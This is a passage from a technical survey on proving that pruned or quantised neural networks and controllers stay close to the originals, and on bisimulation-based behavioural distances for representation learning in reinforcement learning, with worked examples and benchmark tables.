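Li, Song and Li (2026), in *SimCert*, consider a worst-case guarantee too strict for many uses, because a single rare input can violate it. Their tool, which handles both pruning and quantisation, instead proves that the difference between the two networks' outputs stays within the limit for at least a given fraction of the inputs in a region. The guaranteed fraction can be much lower than the true one. In their example, the input x is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the difference lies between 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x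 + 0.40, and the limit is 0.5. Their method guarantees that the difference stays within the limit with probability at least 0.236, up from 0.139 with an older inequality. But the difference can exceed the limit only if x is below about −0.56, so the true probability is at least 0.77.

As with finite models built from samples, rare exceptions can greatly affect a controller, because the plant may settle near them and encounter them at almost every step.

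### When the new network must choose the same class

A classifier picks the class with the highest score, so users may not care about small changes in the scores. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) describes two kinds of equivalence. A bound on γ suits networks that estimate numbers. Top-1 equivalence, which suits classifiers, requires both networks to choose the same class for every input in the region. A small γ does not guarantee top-1 equivalence, because if the two highest scores are 2.00 and 1.99, a change of 0.01 in each can reverse their order.

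Differential verification does not help prove top-1 equivalence. On the retrained digit networks, VeryDiff proved 1,433 of 2,400 queries without tracking the difference and 1,401 when tracking it. Where the old network's two highest scores are equal, any positive bound on γ would allow the class to change, so computing the bound takes time without helping the proof.

Teuber and colleagues therefore require the same class only where the old network is confident. Classifiers usually convert their scores into confidences that add up to 1. If a class has confidence p of at least 0.5, its score exceeds every other score by at least ln(p/(1 − p)). When each score changes by at most γ, this lead shrinks by at most 2γ. The new network therefore chooses the same class whenever

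$$2\gamma<\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The limit of γ = 1 in the digit experiments thus preserves every classification with a confidence above 0.881.

VeryDiff can also check the confidence condition directly. Teuber and colleagues tested this on small networks that classify particle jets at the Large Hadron Collider, with much larger input regions and a ten-minute limit. Out of 1,600 queries, VeryDiff proved 77 and found real counterexamples for 1,427, while α,β-CROWN proved 18. The low number of proofs mostly reflects real differences between the networks. In one network, for instance, removing 30% of the neurons lowered accuracy from 75% to 46%, even after retraining.

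The distinction also matters for controllers that select from a list of actions, such as ACAS Xu. If the new network outputs the same advisory as the old one at every state the aircraft can reach, the system's behaviour is unchanged and the old proof still holds in full. But if it outputs a left turn where the old one gave a right turn, the flight paths may separate widely, however small γ is.

### From an output gap to a whole run

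For a network that outputs a continuous control signal, the engineer first needs γ. *Closed-Form Robustness Bounds for Second-Order Pruning of Neural Controller Policies* (Shamrai, 2025) gives a formula that bounds γ without a verifier. If pruning changes one layer, γ is at most the size of that change times a constant, which depends on the sizes of the inputs, the biases and the other layers' weights. When pruning changes several layers, Shamrai adds up the separate bounds, but the sum can be too small. For example, if two successive weights both rise from 1 to 1.1, an input of 1 gives 1.21 instead of 1, a change of 0.21, but the formula gives 0.2. Calculating each layer's bound with the new weights of the layers already changed corrects this. Shamrai reports no experiments and notes that the bounds cover the control signal at one moment, not whole trajectories.

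To extend such a bound to trajectories, let F(x, u) be the plant's next state from state x under input u. The old network π and the new network π̂ give the systems

$$x'=F(x,\pi(x)),\qquad y'=F(y,\hat\pi(y)).$$

Assume the following:

- under the old network, one step multiplies the distance between any two states by at most ρ;
- changing the plant's input by some amount changes its next state by at most the same amount (unit input gain);
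- the two networks' outputs differ by at most γ at every state y that the new system visits.

Now compare both next states with F(y, π(y)), the state that the old network would produce from y. By the triangle inequality,

$$|x'-y'|\le |F(x,\pi(x))-F(y,\pi(y))|+|F(y,\pi(y))-F(y,\hat\pi(y))|\le \rho\,|x-y|+\gamma .$$

If both systems start in the same state, their distance after k steps is therefore at most

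$$\gamma\,(1+\rho+\dots+\rho^{k-1})=\gamma\,\frac{1-\rho^k}{1-\rho}.$$

With γ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.8, the earlier bound e/(1 − ρ) for an error of e per step keeps the distance below 0.25. With ρ = 1.05, the bound is 1.05ᵏ − 1, which is about 130 after 100 steps. A constant error can make the distance grow exactly this fast, as with the biased pair with factor 1.1, and the distance would then stay within a safety margin of 0.25 for only four steps.

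For ρ below 1, the formula also gives the largest change for which the old proof still applies. If the old system always stays more than m away from the unsafe set, the new system is safe as long as γ ≤ (1 − ρ)m. With ρ = 0.8 and m = 0.1, γ can be at most 0.02. For a temporal logic formula, m is the smallest robustness degree of any trajectory of the old system.

The bound on γ must hold at the states the new system visits, which the engineer does not know in advance. Suppose the engineer has verified γ = 0.05 for states between −1 and 1, and the old system always stays between −0.7 and 0.7. As long as the new system is in the verified region, its next state is within 0.25 of the old system's, so it is between −0.95 and 0.95. This is still inside the verified region, so the same argument applies to each later step, and the new system never leaves.

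Finding ρ can be harder than finding γ. ρ describes how quickly errors die out in the old system, which depends on the network and the plant together. If ρ is below 1, the system is incrementally stable. One approach is to bound how much a small change in the network's input can change its output. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this by comparing two runs of one network on slightly different inputs. When the bounds are too loose, the tool splits the problem according to the sign of the difference at a chosen neuron. On 817 problems, it solved more than tools that split on the neurons of each run separately.

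A bound on the network's sensitivity does not by itself show that the network stabilises the plant. Suppose x′ = 1.1x + u and the network outputs u = −0.3x, so that x′ = 0.8x and ρ = 0.8. If we know only that the output changes by at most 0.3 per unit of x, we can conclude only that ρ ≤ 1.1 + 0.3 = 1.4, because the output might change in the same direction as x. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) instead trains the controller together with a distance in which the whole loop provably contracts.

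The engineer can also analyse the new loop directly. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) treats the plant and the network as a single function from one state to the next, and computes a set that contains every possible next state from a given box. If this set lies inside the box, a system that starts in the box never leaves it. This proof needs neither γ nor ρ, but the engineer has to repeat it for every new network.

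### Unseen inputs, memory and larger networks

A bound on γ covers only the region that the engineer checked. In the digit experiments, these regions contained small changes to 100 reference images, so the bounds do not cover other images. Controllers trained by imitation have a related problem. *Generalizable Optimal Control with Transformers* (2026) points out that engineers measure the training error on the expert's trajectories, while the deployed controller generates its own. A small training error therefore does not give the γ that the closed-loop calculation needs, even on average.

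A recurrent network also has a memory, called its hidden state, which it updates at every step. Suppose one network multiplies its memory by 0.99 at each step and another by 0.98, and both then add an input of 1. If they start from the same memory, their values after one step differ by only 1% of that starting value. But over many steps, the first network's memory approaches 100 and the second's 50. The engineer therefore has to include the memory in the state of the system and bound its error over the whole run.

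*Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) states this requirement explicitly for neural controllers from which a finite-state controller can be extracted. To transfer a guarantee from the finite controller to the neural one, the hidden state must stay close to its intended value for every valid input and run length. The chosen action's score must also exceed each of the others by more than the remaining error in the hidden state can change the difference. Two separately trained networks may store the same information in different forms, so comparing their hidden states requires a distance between learned representations, a subject of the next section.

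Network size is the other main limit. Deciding whether γ stays below a given value, or whether two ReLU networks always choose the same class, is coNP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. The largest networks in the VeryDiff experiments had 3,072 hidden neurons. Depth causes more difficulty than width because approximation errors accumulate from layer to layer. Tracking the difference helped less with four hidden layers than with two. Teuber and colleagues therefore suggest that engineers who plan to verify equivalence make their networks wider instead of deeper. They also note that the available equivalence verifiers do not fully account for rounding errors in computer arithmetic, so a proof with almost no margin may not hold for the installed network.

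Formal equivalence checks exist for much larger models, but they test whether two implementations of the same model compute the same function. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) compares implementations in two software frameworks. Related tools check that the function stays the same after engineers divide the work among many processors. One of them, TrainVerify, covers the distributed training of large language models and checks it in stages with smaller arrays to keep the task manageable. Several others use algebraic rules to rewrite one implementation's sequence of operations into the other's. Pruning, quantisation and retraining change the function itself, so a proof that two implementations are equivalent does not bound the effect of these changes.

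## Behavioural distances in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn rewards. If its input is a camera image, it almost never receives exactly the same image twice, so it needs a way to recognise that two images show the same situation. Behavioural distances do this by comparing situations according to the rewards that can follow.

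The usual model in reinforcement learning is a Markov decision process. Taking action a in state s earns a reward r(s, a), here between 0 and 1, and leads to a random next state with distribution P(s, a). The optimal value V(s) is the largest expected total reward that any policy (a rule for choosing actions) can earn from s, where a reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ and the discount factor γ is below 1.

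### Reward gaps plus discounted transport

Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a paper that first appeared in 2004, define the distance D between two states by

$$D(s,t)=\max_a\Big\{|r(s,a)-r(t,a)|+\gamma\,K_D\big(P(s,a),P(t,a)\big)\Big\}.$$

Here K_D is the Kantorovich distance, the smallest average of D that any coupling of the two next moves can give. (They also multiply the reward gap by 1 − γ, which only changes the scale.) D is zero exactly when the states are bisimilar, which here means that every action earns the same reward in both states and has the same probability of leading to each class of bisimilar states.

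The distance bounds the difference in optimal values, |V(s) − V(t)| ≤ D(s, t). To prove this, start with V₀ = 0 and D₀ = 0 and compute better and better approximations. Dₙ₊₁ is the right-hand side of the equation above with Dₙ in place of D, and

$$V_{n+1}(s)=\max_a\big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V_n(s')\big\},$$

where s′ is the random next state. Suppose |Vₙ(u) − Vₙ(v)| ≤ Dₙ(u, v) for all pairs, which is true for n = 0. Fix an action and couple the next moves from s and t. The two expected values of Vₙ differ by at most the average of Dₙ under the coupling, and the best coupling makes this average equal to the Kantorovich distance. So for every action, the amounts in braces for s and t differ by at most Dₙ₊₁(s, t). Their maxima over the actions then differ by at most the same number. Letting n grow gives the result.

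To shrink a model, one can pick some seed states and merge each with states within a radius b of it. Any two states in a cluster are then at most 2b apart. The merged model averages rewards and transition probabilities over each cluster. Let E be the largest difference between a state's optimal value and that of its cluster. For any action, replacing s by another member of its cluster changes the reward plus the discounted future value by at most 2b. Using the merged model's values for the next states adds at most γE. Therefore E ≤ 2b + γE, and

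$$E\le \frac{2b}{1-\gamma}.$$

With b = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, merging changes optimal values by at most 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 10. *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012) extends the approach to continuous states.

### Four states and one action

A version of their four-state example has a single action. With γ = 0.9, let the states be as follows:

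- u loops for ever and earns nothing;
- v loops for ever and earns 0.1 per step;
- s earns nothing and moves to v with probability 0.5, otherwise to u;
- t earns nothing and moves to v with probability 0.52, otherwise to u.

No two of these states are bisimilar. The distance between u and v satisfies D(u, v) = 0.1 + 0.9 D(u, v), so it is 1. The best coupling of the moves from s and t sends them to different states with probability 0.02, so D(s, t) = 0.9 · 0.02 · 1 = 0.018. The optimal values of u, v, s and t are 0, 1, 0.45 and 0.468, so the bound is exact for both pairs.

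Merging s and t gives a state that moves to v with probability 0.51 and has value 0.459. The true error is 0.009, while the formula with b = 0.018 allows 0.36. A tighter bound by Ferns and colleagues uses average distances within clusters and gives 0.09. Both bounds allow for a new error at every step, but this system leaves the merged state after one step and never returns.

With several actions, D itself can overestimate the difference in optimal value between two states. Suppose the states share an excellent action and a useless one, and the useless one earns 0 in the first state and 0.3 in the second. Their optimal values can be equal, but D is at least 0.3 because the maximum includes actions that no good policy would choose.

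### Affordable versions

Computing D can take longer than solving the original problem. *Approximate Policy Iteration with Bisimulation Metrics* (Kemertas and Jepson, 2022) gives a worst-case time that grows slightly faster than the fifth power of the number of states, so ten times as many states can take over 100,000 times as long.

In 2020 Pablo Samuel Castro proposed fixing a policy π and averaging rewards and transition probabilities over the actions π chooses. This removes the maximum over actions. The resulting distance D_π bounds the difference between states' values under π, but π may be far from optimal.

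MICo, which Castro and colleagues introduced in 2021, also replaces the best coupling with independent moves, so the program can estimate the distance from pairs of recorded transitions. In the four-state example, the MICo distance between s and t is 0.45. But the distance from s to itself is also 0.45, because two independent moves from s lead to different states half the time. The value bound still holds but is much looser.

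Kemertas and Jepson show that a range of distances lies between these two extremes. They use Sinkhorn distances, which restrict how far the coupling may depart from independence and are faster to compute. All these distances satisfy the same value bounds, but the faster ones to compute overestimate how far apart states are, so merging states within a given radius leaves more of them.

### Training an encoder to imitate the distance

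When observations are images, a neural network called an encoder turns each one into a short list of numbers, its code. The encoder is trained to make the distance between two codes equal the behavioural distance between the situations they represent, so two views of a road that differ only in their clouds should get the same code.

The first deep methods date from 2020 and 2021. Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), which Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, introduced, draws pairs of recorded transitions and trains the encoder to reduce

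$$\Big(\|z-z'\|_1-|r-r'|-\gamma\,W_2\big(\hat P(z),\hat P(z')\big)\Big)^2 .$$

Here z and z′ are the two codes, r and r′ are the recorded rewards, and P̂ is a second network that predicts the next code as a normal distribution. W₂ is a variant of the Kantorovich distance with a simple formula for normal distributions. The program updates the encoder, the predictor and the policy in turn, and the policy receives only the codes. In simulated robot tasks with natural videos in the background, DBC performed better than the methods of the time that learned codes by reconstructing the image.

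### Sparse rewards collapse the codes

Every distance D_π is at most the largest reward gap divided by 1 − γ. If the program has not yet found any reward, every reward gap in its data is zero, so giving all observations the same code satisfies the training objective perfectly. The policy then cannot distinguish situations, which makes it harder to find a reward.

In *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021) identified this problem and the opposite one, in which codes grow without limit. They bounded the size of the codes, rewarded the program for reaching states it predicted badly, and trained the codes to reveal which action the program had taken.

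A newer remedy replaces recorded rewards with random samples from a reward predictor. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*, prove that the noise in these samples keeps the largest expected distance above zero even where all rewards are zero. But equal noise everywhere would put all unrewarded states equally far apart, whether or not they differ. Any useful structure must therefore come from the predictions. The predictor is trained on sums of several future rewards.

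The problem remains even when rewards are removed altogether. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) argues that, for some uses, states can be meaningfully treated as equivalent without rewards if they evolve similarly under the same actions, and it expresses this using the transition term alone. However, giving every state the same code satisfies an equation with only that term, so another part of the training has to keep the codes apart.

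### A small training loss is not a value bound

Suppose the expression inside the square had absolute value at most e for every pair of states, and used exact rewards, exact transitions and the same distance throughout. The distance between codes would then be within e/(1 − γ) of D_π, and the value bound would hold with that extra error. Even with e = 0.01, the extra error is 1 when γ = 0.99.

Training does not guarantee even this. The loss is an average over recorded pairs, so it can be small while some pairs have large errors. The predictor is approximate, and some of the recorded rewards come from older policies. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong add that DBC uses one distance between codes and another between predictions, which violates the conditions for proving that a unique metric exists. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026)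 derives a value bound that includes the encoder's error, but we cannot infer the size of that error from a falling training loss.

Roh, Bae and Choi (2026), in *PAMD*, show that the loss can fall without improving the codes. They froze an encoder and let an unrestricted network learn the distance between the encoder's codes. The loss quickly fell close to zero, although the codes had not changed. When they used such a network in actual training on a walking task, returns (total rewards per run) dropped substantially.

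Codes can also retain irrelevant details. In the experiments in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026), codes became much more sensitive to noise when the noise was correlated over time, apparently because the transition predictor had learned to predict it. Missing transitions can also bias the distances when a program learns only from recorded data, as *SAVGO* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work.

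### The distance changes with the policy

An agent may be in either of two rooms, only one of which has a battery charger. Under a policy that always stands still, it earns no reward in either room, so D_π between them is zero and the encoder may give both the same code. An agent that acts only on the codes cannot then learn to use the charger in one room and leave the other room.

Kemertas and Jepson bound how much D_π can change when the policy does. With γ = 0.9, the bound is 200 times the largest change in the policy's action probabilities at any state, so a change of 0.01 may shift distances by up to 2, when the largest possible distance is 10. They also bound how far the learned policy can fall short of the optimum when the program repeatedly merges states and improves the policy. Even with exact distances and improvement steps, merging states within a radius of 0.01 allows a shortfall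 of up to 3.6 if the policies converge. If the policies keep changing, the bound is 36, which is useless because no value exceeds 10.

Smaller policy updates help to group states correctly. In a test with 200 states that formed 20 classes, updates that only partly replaced the old policy produced correct or nearly correct classes, whereas the grouping kept changing when updates replaced the policy fully.

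Averaging over a policy can hide differences as well. If the policy chooses two actions equally often, a state where they earn 0 and 1 has the same average reward as one where they earn 1 and 0. In *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) also criticise the usual reward gap as imprecise. They measure distances between state–action pairs instead and adapt the weights of rewards and next states during training.

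### How much does the metric itself contribute?

Most of these methods combine the metric loss with other objectives, so a high return does not show which part helped. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, compared five metric methods with two baselines on 20 tasks with numerical inputs and 14 with images, in 370 configurations of task and noise. The baselines were SAC, a standard learning algorithm with no extra objective, and DeepMDP, which trains its codes to predict the reward and the next code but uses no metric.

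SimSR was the best method on most numerical tasks and RAP on most image tasks. Both are metric methods from 2022. DBC was consistently the worst, and the two baselines were competitive on both kinds of task. Luo and colleagues then added layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales each code, on six numerical tasks. The table gives the average return over these tasks, out of a possible 1,000. DBC-normed is DBC with bounded codes.

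| Method | Metric loss | Without added normalisation | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | no | 435 | 546 |
| DeepMDP | no | 364 | 790 |
| DBC | yes | 226 | 312 |
| DBC-normed | yes | 520 | 570 |
| MICo | yes | 411 | 516 |
| RAP | yes | 399 | 491 |
| SimSR | yes | 776 | 772 |

Normalisation alone brought DeepMDP level with SimSR, which already had its own form of normalisation. SimSR also depended heavily on predicting the next code.

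To isolate the metric, they trained a separate encoder with only the metric loss, on data that a SAC agent collected. They then checked whether observations of the same task state with different noise were encoded closer together than random pairs. The metric loss filtered out some noise, but predicting the next code worked better. Adding the metric loss to next-code prediction generally did not improve it further.

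The way a method measures distances between codes can still matter. Roh and colleagues let the weight of each direction in the code space depend on the pair of codes, but restricted the formula enough that the encoder still had to learn. In a version of DBC with a deterministic predictor, this raised the average return from 350 to 524 on a running task and from 630 to 860 on a finger-spinning task. These experiments compare ways of fitting a behavioural distance, so they don't measure the benefit of using one.

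Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026) avoid distances in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*. Their method, VIBES, trains codes to predict rewards, and to predict the next code as accurately as a second network that is given the whole history. They tested it on six robot tasks with moving backgrounds, changing colours and a shifting camera, using background videos absent from training.

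| Method | Mean return |
|---|---|
| DBC | 68 |
| DreamerV3, which reconstructs images | 277 |
| HRSSM, an earlier bisimulation-based method | 599 |
| VIBES network, trained to reconstruct images | 417 |
| VIBES without the second network | 606 |
| VIBES | 701 |

The methods in the last three rows have largely the same design, so the training objective accounts for most of the difference between them. Even without the second network, VIBES had a higher mean than every earlier method in the comparison. But in two robot-arm tasks where the background stayed fixed during each run, VIBES and DreamerV3 did not differ significantly, although VIBES had a third as many learned parameters.

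### Certificates and training signals

The distance of Ferns and colleagues gives a certificate when the model is finite, its rewards and probabilities are known, and the program computes D for every pair. The program can safely stop early if it adds the largest possible remaining error, which is γⁿ/(1 − γ) after n rounds. With γ = 0.9, this error falls below 0.01 after 66 rounds. The policy-dependent, MICo and Sinkhorn versions also give certificates under these conditions, though those that fix a policy certify only that policy's values.

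If the probabilities are estimates that may be wrong by up to δ for any set of next states, every optimal value may shift by up to γδ/(1 − γ)². For δ = 0.001 and γ = 0.9, this adds 0.09 to the possible error of a value computed from the merged model. The certificate concerns expected reward, so it covers safety only as far as the rewards penalise unsafe behaviour.

DBC, SimSR, RAP, PAMD, VIBES and the method of Liang and colleagues provide only a training signal. So does MICo when a neural network learns the distance. Freed and colleagues prove that VIBES would produce a bisimulation if its codes could predict perfectly, but their encoder adds noise that makes perfect prediction impossible, and they do not bound the loss of value. An engineer who needs a guarantee for a controller trained with any of these methods must verify the finished encoder and policy together, as with any other neural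 network.
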